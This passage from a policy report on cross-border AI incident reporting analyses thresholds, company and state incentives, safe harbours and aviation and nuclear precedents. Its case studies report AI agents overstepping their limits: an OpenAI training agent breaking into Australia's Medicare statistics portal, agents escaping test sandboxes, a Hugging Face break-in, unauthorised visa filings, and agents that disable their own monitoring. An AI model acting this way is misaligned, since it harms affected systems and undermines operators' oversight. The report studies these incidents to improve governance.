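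| 5. Harm | Is there a recognised kind of harm, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Level 2 or 3 for one image, 4 or 5 for all of them |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require other countries? | Yes, so escalate |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Not needed for the result |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a flaw that others may share? | Not needed for the result |

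Without criterion 4, assessors would have judged each picture separately and discarded them all.

The framework escalated five of the ten incidents: the Grok images, a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a network of websites that planted propaganda in AI training data. Two incidents led to alerts: the exposed database of a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The framework discarded the other three. It discarded an alleged ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the use of AI for military targeting because it fell under an exemption. The third was OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. AI might have given a warning in that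 case, but it did not cause the attack.

The results depend more on judgement than the flowchart suggests. Gomez and colleagues say the Grok images reached level 4 or 5 when taken together, but never rose above level 3 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions, because those descriptions don't account well for distress or loss of dignity. Another team might have discarded the case. The researchers also chose the incidents themselves and had no independent answer key, so the test can show how a threshold fails but not how often.

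It identified four features of current laws that cause regulators to miss incidents.

- The laws usually wait for confirmed harm, which the developer may never see.
- They judge each incident alone, so many small harms with one cause never add up to a reportable one.
- Some legal tests are impractical to apply in a hurry. To decide whether an incident infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a company would first have to list all those obligations and work out what a breach of each looks like in its data.
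- The laws look for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people a week, or 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That is a continuing condition, with no day on which a deadline could start.

The Hugging Face break-in was not among the ten, but it also exposes a weakness in the framework. Criterion 3 would escalate it at once because OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but criterion 2 is applied first and excludes anything that existing law exempts. If Küsters is right about the research exemption, the framework would exclude the best-known AI incident of the year without anyone considering what the agents had done. Applying criterion 3 before criterion 2 would fix this, but governments would then have to accept the same order for military systems.

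### Vague, precise and low thresholds

A vague threshold lets a state justify not reporting. Northland can decide that the break-in was not "serious", much as a government can decide that a release of radiation has no "radiological safety significance" abroad. Vague wording can also cover incidents that nobody imagined when writing it, and a court can later hold a state to the spirit of the rule. But that requires a court with jurisdiction and another state that has found out about the incident, both of which are unlikely between rivals.

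A precise threshold is harder to dispute but easier to stay under. SB 53's limits of 50 people and $1 billion leave out a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes them documented psychological harm. The company also does much of the counting. Suppose three of its agents each cause $400 million of damage. The company must report the damage if it counts as one incident, because the total is $1.2 billion, but not if it counts as three. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" without saying how to group related ones, so the company will probably choose the count that suits it.

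Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers failures of computer systems at banks and other financial firms. DORA sets several moderate thresholds, including effects on more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two member states, and losses above €100,000. A firm would struggle to stay below all of them at once. But while a bank knows who its clients are and when its service went down, the developer of an escaped agent may not know how many networks the agent entered or how much their owners lost.

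A low threshold avoids most of these arguments. Companies that test self-driving cars on California's roads must report collisions, and it is usually obvious when a car has hit something. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on media accounts. The database listed 75 incidents with self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, recorded on average 170 days late.

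The collision reports are useful partly because the companies also report how many miles their cars drive. Without a figure like that, an incident count combines how dangerous a system is, how much people use it, and how willing its owner is to report. If Northland reports forty near misses and a rival reports none, Northland may simply have looked harder. Governments that treat the count as a ranking would punish Northland for looking harder, much as governments punished South Africa for its sequencing by imposing travel bans.

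Low thresholds can also overwhelm whoever reads the reports. Suppose an international office can examine 50 reports a month. With a low threshold it receives 1,000, of which 10 describe something dangerous, and if it picks 50 at random it will find one dangerous case every two months on average. With a higher threshold it receives only 100 reports, and 4 of the 10 dangerous incidents go unreported, but the office will find an average of 3 a month, six times as many. The low threshold can do better if the office sorts reports well, and AI systems could probably do much of the sorting. A state could also try to hide a serious incident by reporting it along with hundreds of trivial ones.

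### Reporting before harm, and adding incidents up

The health regulations avoid some of these problems by listing diseases that states must always report, however few people are ill. Criterion 3 applies the same idea to AI. The theft of a model's weights is its strongest candidate for such a list, because the developer could report it without having to estimate harm that it cannot see.

Loss of control is harder to list because companies can disagree about when it begins. OpenAI's staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission on 26 May, nearly seven weeks before the break-in. A list that included any unauthorised action outside the test environment would have required a report then. It would also have covered the 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model sent to the State Department, none of which the department processed. This extra reporting seems reasonable if the first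 report is only a few lines long. Gomez and Machado suggest replacing hard-to-apply legal tests with measurable ones before an incident happens. An unauthorised connection to an outside computer would be a good candidate.

No list can include an incident that nobody has thought of, as happened with SARS in 2002. A treaty would therefore also need a general clause, which would bring back some of the vagueness. Negotiators would also argue over what to list. States with leading AI companies would probably agree to list theft by criminals, which they have reason to report anyway, but resist listing incidents in which a model disables its own monitoring.

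Another way to require reports before harm occurs is to tie them to the developer's own promises. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a company report within 24 hours any event that weakens a claim in its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. If the safety case includes the claim that agents under test cannot reach the internet, the company would have to report any agent that does, even if it harms nobody. The rule can cover new systems without a new list of reportable events. But the company writes the safety case, so it can reduce its duty to report by claiming less. Although a regulator could reject a weak safety case, a foreign government would have to see it to judge it, and safety cases contain much of what states want to keep from rivals.

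Research exemptions need a separate fix, because a better reporting trigger has no effect on research the law doesn't cover. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Küsters points out that aviation investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those of certified aircraft. Laws could exempt research that stays inside the laboratory and end the exemption once a model reaches someone else's systems. That rule would cover the Hugging Face and port incidents, but not an agent that disables its monitoring inside the laboratory.

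Requiring companies to count related incidents together would address another gap, because incidents too small to report individually can reveal a larger problem. DORA already requires financial firms to combine failures that share a root cause. The EU's Code allows companies to put similar incidents in one report, according to act legal, but that saves paperwork and does not make small incidents reportable. In the break-ins during Irregular's tests, for example, each developer could have seen its own case as a minor mistake in one test, but together the cases pointed to a problem with how several companies tested their models.

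Small incidents can be added up only if someone receives reports of them. Within one company or country, a regulator can demand those reports. Between countries, Northland would have to send an international office details of minor incidents that no threshold yet obliges it to report, so that the office could tell it whether they added up to something serious. States may agree to this if the reports leave out company names and technical details. The office could use such reports to count how often agents escape from tests, but often couldn't tell whether two escapes had the same cause.

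## AI companies as the first to know

Even a treaty with a well-chosen threshold would bind only governments, and a government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it. In the port case, Northland's ministers might be willing to warn Southland but never learn of the engineer's discovery, because a manager at the company decided it didn't matter. The **first holder** of the news, the person or body that first learns of an incident, is usually the company that built or runs the AI system.

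Many warnings could be lost before they reach the affected state. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company notices 80 percent of the break-ins its agents commit and reports 60 percent of those to its government, which passes on half of those reports to the affected state. The affected state would then be warned about 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, or 24 percent, of the break-ins. The table shows how this result changes when one of the numbers changes.

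| Situation | Company notices | Company reports it | Home state passes it on | Affected state is warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 24% |
| Company notices everything | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Company reports all it notices | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Home state passes on all it hears | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 48% |
| Company reports directly to the affected state | 0.8 | 0.6 | not needed | 48% |
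| The same, but the company is half as willing | 0.8 | 0.3 | not needed | 24% |

Even if Northland's government passed on everything it heard, Southland would still not hear about 52 percent of the break-ins. Southland might take the missing reports for cheating and stop reporting its own incidents, although Northland's government had kept every promise.

A direct duty to tell the affected state also doubles the share from 24 to 48 percent, provided the company is as willing to tell a foreign government as its own. If it is only half as willing, the share stays at 24 percent. With both routes open, Southland would get a warning in 58 percent of cases if the company's two decisions were unrelated. But a company that hides an incident from one government will probably hide it from the other too, which would keep the figure near 48 percent.

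A company may report less if it knows its government will forward every report to foreign governments. If perfect forwarding cut the share it reports from 60 to 30 percent, the affected state would again learn of only 24 percent of incidents.

### The Medicare break-in

In June 2026, OpenAI was training an experimental model that lacked the usual safeguards and that it did not intend to release. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's account. One training task was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them.

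The agent tried and failed to get past the access controls of a national health statistics institute. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate figures from Australia's national health insurance system. On 18 June (early on the 19th in Australia), it got behind the public part of the site, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI and the government both say it saw no patient records.

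Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare breach. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack in July had led the company to review old training runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament in November.

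OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2:42 a.m. Canberra time on 10 September. It used an address where the agency collects reports of security flaws from the public. In the email, which Information Age quotes, OpenAI said one of its models had run its own commands on the server through the portal's public pages, without logging in. The model had read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI reported "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials" and offered a briefing.

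Staff at Services Australia first saw the email the next afternoon, during a daily sweep of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The table uses Australian dates.

| Period | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not know | 19 June | 12 August | 54 at most |
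| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August | 10 September | 29 at least |
| The news travels within the Australian government | 10 September | 19 September | 9 |
| The government knows but the public does not | 19 September | 24 September | 5 |

News reports often combine the first two periods. According to the summary above Fortune's *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long* (2026), OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose the breach, while Fischer and Presta write that it waited a month. Twelve weeks passed between the break-in and the email, but OpenAI could have withheld the news for only the last four. A strict deadline counted from discovery would have removed most of those four weeks. Only better monitoring, at OpenAI or at Services Australia, could have shortened the other eight.

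OpenAI has since admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. The email was unreliable despite the wait. It had reported no evidence that the model retrieved credentials, but the company's public statement on 29 September listed them among the things retrieved. The statement also described activity at three other Australian bodies: the national statistics institute, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and Victoria's health department. Much of what the models collected there seems to have been public, but OpenAI couldn't tell whether Victoria had meant to expose some of it.

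The choice of address is partly understandable, since an independent researcher who had found the same flaw would have written to that inbox. But OpenAI's own model had used the flaw, and OpenAI had better contacts in Canberra. Correspondence from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet includes a request in May 2025 for a meeting with OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Emails released by the industry department, DISR (2026), include confidential advance notice that OpenAI planned to open an Australian office. The company evidently knew whom to contact with good news, but its security staff may not have asked the colleagues who dealt with ministers.

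Australia learned of the break-in when OpenAI wrote directly to Services Australia, which it had no clear legal duty to do. The US government has no part in any published account of the warning, and it is not public whether anyone in Washington knew before 10 September. No federal law clearly required OpenAI to tell American officials, so they may have had nothing to pass on.

### Australia's response

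Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was in New York for the UN General Assembly when he announced the break-in, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" to notify the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. An inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials had not been confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, twelve days after the email.

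OpenAI apologised on 29 September. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), Albanese replied that the company had been very constructive and open since the breach came to light. A week later, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon promised immediate notice of future breaches, a review of tests going back to November 2025, and support for mandatory reporting. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

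Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Two days after the hearing, Anthropic told the US State Department about the visa applications one of its models had filed. It had discovered them in late September, at least eight days before reporting them. That was not immediate, but it was much faster than OpenAI's four weeks.

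Australia has not yet made AI incident reporting mandatory. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a "rapid review". One is to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, and the review also raised options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

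Albanese announced more definite plans the same day. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) lists breach reporting and independent checks of the most advanced models, overseen by a new regulator. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds risk assessments and security controls. The duties would apply to companies that develop and operate such models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

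The government did not publish the review's findings. One of the agencies that carried out the review, Services Australia, had itself missed the intrusion and taken a day and a half to notice the email. An affected state may have its own failures to hide, so a company that reports to it can't assume that other possible victims will learn from the incident.

### What a company stands to lose and gain

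The reporting formula applies to companies as well as states, but its quantities differ. For a company, much of the cost of reactions, *c*, consists of lawsuits. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Hoefer explains that such cases discourage candour because a good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to prove.

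It is unclear how much a company would have to pay in damages. Fischer and Presta note that the main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intended to gain unauthorised access, which is hard to prove when an AI agent acted without instructions. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but some experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents. A company's lawyers will probably advise it to stay silent as long as they cannot estimate the damages.

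One proposal is **strict liability**, under which a company pays for harm its system causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that this might not work and could curtail open-source AI. It would also remove a company's incentive to leave details out of an incident report, but strengthen its incentive not to report at all. Suppose an agent does damage worth 10 and the victim can sue only if the company reports the incident. Under a fault-based rule, the victim might have a 30 percent chance of winning after a brief notice and a 70 percent chance after a full account that shows engineers ignored an alarm. The company would then pay an average of 3 after the brief notice and 7 after the full account. Under strict liability, it would pay 10 either way.

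A report can also reveal trade secrets. To explain the Medicare break-in, OpenAI had to describe how it trains models on research questions with live access to the internet, which is mildly useful to a competitor. Rivals can gain from the bad publicity too, as Orr's remark in Sydney suggests. The effect on a company's share value is harder to predict. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and news of an escaped agent could lower the price of those shares. But if investors later found out that the company had hidden the escape, they could also sue.

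A company's main reasons to report an incident are to keep the public's trust and to avoid the risk that the incident comes out anyway. In an August survey that Pearlman cites, 44 percent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity. OpenAI wants offices, customers and data centres in countries like Australia, so it has a lot to lose from looking evasive. Albanese objected to the delay and the email as well as to the break-in. A phone call in August would probably have spared OpenAI some of his criticism, though not his concern that an agent had entered a government system.

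Prompt disclosure does not guarantee a mild response. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications itself, but the White House still issued a statement about "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems, even though none of the applications had been processed and the State Department said nobody had hacked its systems. A company that thinks outsiders are unlikely to discover an incident may conclude that Anthropic would have done better to keep quiet.

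### Why a home state may prefer not to know

A government that receives a report has to decide what to do with it, and in the *Corfu Channel* case Albania was liable because it must have known of the danger. A treaty that punished states only for knowingly hiding an incident would therefore reward ignorance. Suppose the companies in each of two home states have 100 incidents and notice 80. The state with a domestic reporting law hears of 48 and passes them all on. The state without one hears only of the 8 that companies volunteer and passes those on. Both have complied fully, but the second has had far fewer reports to deal with.

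The health regulations address this by obliging states to make hospitals and local officials report to higher authorities. An AI treaty could likewise oblige states to make their companies report incidents, and to check that the companies look for them. Because laws are public, other states could check that a government has passed such a law more easily than they could verify any single report, though it would be harder for them to see whether the government enforces it.

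Home states also have reasons to protect their leading AI companies. These companies bring in investment, and armed forces and ministries increasingly depend on their products, so a foreign ban after an incident would hurt the home state as well. A government that believes it is in a race has a further reason, because it will not want to give other countries grounds to exclude its best competitor. The same White House statement that criticised Anthropic says "America will lead the world in Super Intelligence", though it adds that innovation is no excuse for compromising security.

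A government has a stronger motive to make companies report attacks on its own agencies than attacks on those of other countries. The White House demanded immediate disclosure after an Anthropic model had used a State Department form, about two weeks after Albanese had made the Medicare break-in public. The visa applications were not its only reason to act, since it had already obtained an accord on safeguards from the leading companies in late September.

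Affected states may protect AI companies as well. Pearlman notes that Australia's government is keen for American AI companies to invest there. That interest may help explain why Albanese's tone softened within a week, and it gives companies some reason to expect forgiveness if they report an incident.

### From company to government in the United States, the EU and China

**The United States** demands reports but has not said what happens to a company that fails to make them. On 9 October 2026 the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that notification "is not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, found no penalties or means of enforcement in the demand. The officials told Anthropic that they expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Those "entities" would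 literally include a foreign agency whose website an AI agent had entered. But the officials did not mention telling foreign governments, and they singled out "harmed Americans" when they discussed remedies.

A few days later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary federal guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer describes its main innovation, a category called a "super intelligence control incident". "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. An incident counts if an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected.

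The Medicare break-in would easily fit this definition, and an agent that disables its monitoring in the laboratory might too. An agent that someone has tricked into misbehaving would not. The guidance also covers near misses. Under it, companies should preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs, and look for root causes before restarting a system.

Companies can send such reports to all three agencies. The NSA protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so it might have reasons other than public safety to study how an agent got into another government's server. A foreign government would have reason to worry about companies sending these reports to the NSA, even if the NSA never misused one.

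The US government has also set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group could help American banks and power companies fix a flaw that an agent has found, but it does not require anyone to warn a foreign victim. Emil Michael, the defence official in charge of designing the federal reporting process, was still working on it with the companies in mid-November.

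The European Union already imposes a direct duty on American companies to report incidents, though the scope of that duty depends on disputed definitions. It can enforce the duty with fines and by limiting access to its large market. Victims outside the EU benefit only if the AI Office chooses to share the information it receives.

**China** has the fastest domestic reporting channel on paper. Under national rules in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. The authorities can reduce or waive penalties for an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. But the rules mainly cover harm to the operator's own network, so it is unclear whether a Chinese company would have to report that its AI agent had entered someone else's network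 abroad.

Another Chinese rule hinders direct warnings. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The same regulation forbids anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese company's AI agent got into an Australian portal through an unpublished flaw in American software, the company could give details of the flaw to the American software maker but probably not to the Australian government.

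China may therefore be good at getting reports from companies but less willing to pass them on. If Chinese companies reported 90 percent of the incidents they noticed and the government passed on 20 percent of those reports, the affected state would hear of 14 percent of incidents (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2), less than at the starting point in the first table. The 90 percent may also be too high, because a company that fears its regulator has the same reason to delay as Wuhan's officials had in 2019, and a four-hour limit doesn't remove that reason.

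### Safe harbours

A **safe harbour** protects those who report promptly and in good faith from some penalties. A company with Northland's starting figures (*c* = 10, *a* = 2 and *s* = 5) reports only if outsiders would discover at least 53 percent of hidden incidents. Suppose fines from the home regulator make up 3 of the 10. If the regulator waives them for companies that report, reporting costs 7 − 2 = 5, while a company caught hiding an incident still pays 15. The threshold falls to 5/15, or 33 percent. If the regulator abolished the fines for everyone, the threshold would fall only to 5/12, or 42 percent, because companies that hid incidents would benefit too.

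If outsiders discover one in five hidden incidents, the company still stays silent. To change that, the safe harbour would have to remove 5 of the 10 in cost, and the remaining cost comes from private plaintiffs, customers, foreign governments and others a home regulator can't speak for. Australia might create a "failure to prevent" offence whatever the US government promises. Even within the United States, an informal promise by federal agencies would not stop a state such as California from suing.

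American officials are considering legal protection for companies that report incidents, but accounts differ on whether they have acted. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November and discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, but adopted nothing. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, says officials urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents for at least 12 months. The post gives two dates for the meeting, so the Reuters account is probably more reliable.

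Other parts of the government have been less reassuring. On 3 December the Justice Department issued a memo on how companies use AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the department does not want to be a "general regulator" but will "investigate and prosecute" misconduct that involves AI. A company deciding whether to report an incident would want to know whether one agency's promise binds prosecutors.

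The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the closest thing to an existing American safe harbour, lapses on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. It protects companies from liability when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the federal government. Even if extended, it would be of limited use for cross-border warnings, because it does not treat foreign governments as parties with whom companies may share. Companies would also have to argue that it covers information about what their own AI agents did.

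A safe harbour with a time limit that runs from discovery would reward companies for not reading their logs, as such limits do in reporting laws, so regulators could protect only companies that search their records regularly. A safe harbour could also stop courts from using a report as evidence, while leaving victims free to prove their case in other ways. In the Medicare case, that would have left Australia with very little evidence, since almost everything it knew about the agent's actions came from OpenAI. It seems better to waive fines but still let courts use the reports and victims bring claims.

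### Whistleblowers, direct duties and contact points

Whistleblower protection would probably improve reporting only slightly. If insiders revealed one in ten of the incidents that a company noticed but withheld, the share of noticed incidents that reached the home state would rise from 60 to 64 percent, and the share of all incidents that reached the affected state would rise from 24 to just under 26 percent. In the Medicare case, an insider could have shortened the four weeks during which OpenAI withheld the news, but not the eight weeks when nobody knew about the incident.

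Current whistleblower protections are also poorly suited to cross-border incidents. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company. It would probably not cover an employee who reported a break-in at a foreign statistics portal, or one who reported to the Australian government. Insiders anywhere can use the anonymous reporting tool that the EU's AI Office has had since November 2025, but European law could do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco whose employer found out.

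Requiring companies to report incidents directly to foreign authorities helps when the home state is unwilling to pass on the information or doesn't have it, but the requirement can be hard to enforce. Australia can threaten a company that has an office and many customers there, but a smaller state may have no local subsidiary to fine. Smaller states would do better to write a joint law, or to ask a larger market such as the EU to share the reports it receives.

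Under direct reporting duties, a developer whose agent touches servers in 30 countries could also face 30 definitions of an incident and 30 deadlines in the same week. A common form would largely solve that problem, and states have little reason to resist one. Home states may resist the duty itself, however, because a company's reports to foreign governments could reveal flaws or capabilities that the home government would rather keep secret. China's ban on sharing unpublished flaws abroad reflects an extreme version of this concern. As a compromise, the company could tell both governments at the same time but send the foreign one only what it needs to protect its systems.

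Named contact points are the cheapest and least controversial remedy. If OpenAI had been able to call a duty officer in Canberra, the Prime Minister's office could have known on 10 September instead of 19 September. Those nine days were about a tenth of the 92 days between the break-in and his office learning of it. The delay did little harm because the agent had finished its work in June. A day and a half in an unread inbox would have mattered much more if the agent had still been inside the portal.

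## Reports to contain harm and reports to learn from failure

A **containment report** is a fast report meant to help others stop or limit harm that is under way. OpenAI could have made one by phoning the Australian government in August to say which portal to repair. A **learning report** is a slower, fuller report meant to help others avoid the same failure. To help other AI companies in this way, OpenAI would have had to explain why a training task gave an agent live access to the internet and why its staff took weeks to find out what the agent had done.

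In the port case, the two reports would have little in common.

| | Containment report | Learning report |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Within hours, before anyone knows the cause | Weeks or months later, after an investigation |
| Content | Which passwords the agent took, which addresses it used, whether it is still running | What the setup mistake was, why no alarm stopped the agent, what the company has changed |
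| Recipient | The port and Southland's government | Every company that runs similar agents, and its regulator |
| Confidentiality | Names the company and the port, but only to those who must act | Can leave out names, but has many readers |
| Payoff to the sender | Possibly large: help from Southland, and less harm to answer for | Small, because the readers get nearly all the benefit |

In the reporting formula, *a* is therefore close to zero for a learning report, but the report can still expose the sender to lawsuits and reveal secrets.

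A report can serve both purposes when many companies share the same flaw. Most readers of OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in in July could treat it as a lesson, but for Anthropic it was closer to a warning, because its own models had been getting out of test environments since April.

### Why everyone would rather read than write

Suppose ten AI companies in several countries each have one near miss a year. A company loses 3 units of value by writing a useful report, through staff time, legal risk and lost secrets, and each of the other nine companies gains 1 unit by reading it. If all ten write, each gains 9 and loses 3, for a net gain of 6. A company that withholds its own report while the other nine write keeps the full 9, but if no company writes, each gets 0.

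This is a collaboration problem with ten players, since a company is better off by 3 if it withholds its report, whatever the others do. Retaliation works badly because, if the nine honest companies punished the tenth by closing the system, each would lose the 5 it still gains from the other eight reports. Rivalry further discourages reporting. If a company counts half of a competitor's gain as its own loss, and two of its readers are competitors, it loses 4 instead of 3 by writing a report.

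One remedy is to let companies read reports only if they also write them. Withholding then earns 0 and writing earns 6, so every company writes something. But a company could earn 8.5 by filing a trivial report that takes 0.5 off its payoff and teaches nobody anything, so someone has to judge whether the reports are any good. The other remedy, which aviation mostly adopted, is to reduce the burden of writing or give the writer a private reward.

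### Aviation: crashes and near misses

States have investigated air crashes together for decades under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The state where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must quickly notify the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the state where the airline is based. Those states may send representatives to take part. The lead state should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year.

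Its main protection is a statement that investigators work to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. States must also keep cockpit recordings and witness statements out of other proceedings, unless an authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm to future investigations.

The first notice under Annex 13 is easy for a state to give, because a crashed airliner is hard to hide. The final report can be harder to release. When a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022 and killed 132 people, American investigators joined the inquiry. Three years later, China's aviation regulator declined to release its findings, saying that disclosure might endanger national security and social stability.

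Even a state that publishes everything may publish too late to prevent another accident. After a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing and the US regulator warned airlines within ten days that a faulty sensor reading could push the aircraft's nose down, but they did not name the software responsible. Indonesia's final report, which explained the failure in full, came out in October 2019, seven months after a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. Flying has become far safer since the 1950s, and investigators' recommendations surely helped, but so did better engines, radar and training, and nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the annex.

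An AI version of Annex 13 would put the affected state in charge of the investigation, with the home state and the developer assisting. That would suit Southland, except that most of the evidence about an AI agent is in its developer's logs, whereas the wreckage of an aircraft is in the state where it crashed.

Near misses need to be handled differently, because usually only the crew knows about them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

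The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, responded with a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so within a year the FAA handed the reports to NASA, the space agency, which does not regulate airlines. In the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), NASA removes identifying details before analysing a report. The rail regulator later made a similar arrangement. NASA says both regulators wanted an independent third party that the public trusted.

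A federal regulation, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a second protection, for cases where the FAA learns of a mistake from someone else, such as an air traffic controller. A pilot who reported the mistake within ten days avoids a fine or suspension, provided that it was unintentional and that the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

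The waiver gives pilots a personal reason to report. Suppose the harm to a pilot from a suspension is 100 and the burden of filling in the form is 1. The report adds almost no risk, so filing is worthwhile once the chance that the FAA would learn of the violation some other way exceeds 1 percent. Northland needed a 53 percent chance of discovery in the earlier example, mostly because its report isn't confidential and sets off everyone's reactions.

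NASA's aviation safety reporting system now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. Wei and Heim write that it regularly produces feedback on hazards and has turned up information that no other source had. This is good evidence of learning but only indirect evidence of fewer crashes. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the reports as a statistically valid sample, and a rise in reports may only mean that more pilots are reporting.

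The European Union requires reports rather than encouraging them with a waiver. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report a long list of events within 72 hours, and their organisations then have 72 hours to tell the national authority. People can report less serious events voluntarily. National authorities enter the reports, without names, into a shared European database.

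The regulation forbids employers to punish staff for what they report, and governments may not prosecute an unintentional breach that they know of only through a report. Staff lose this protection if they acted wilfully or showed gross disregard for an obvious risk. Serious airline accidents in Europe were already rare when the rules took effect in 2015, so the rules' effect on safety is hard to measure. The rules do show that states will share reports of near misses when a law binds all of them and a common court can enforce it, but the main AI powers are not subject to such a court.

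### Nuclear operating experience

The nuclear industry had a failure similar to the TWA crash. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but recovered in time. Eighteen months later the same fault occurred at Three Mile Island, and the operators there made the same mistake. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors had written memos about the danger, but no clear warning reached the plants.

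The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency set up an international exchange of reports on such events around 1980, and the IAEA joined in 1983, which opened it to countries outside the OECD. The exchange is separate from the emergency notices that states send under the 1986 convention. A coordinator in each country selects events that others could learn from and reports them with an analysis of their causes. Participation is voluntary, and only regulators, operators and similar bodies can read the reports. According to Wei and Heim, a country generally needs a working national reporting system before it can join.

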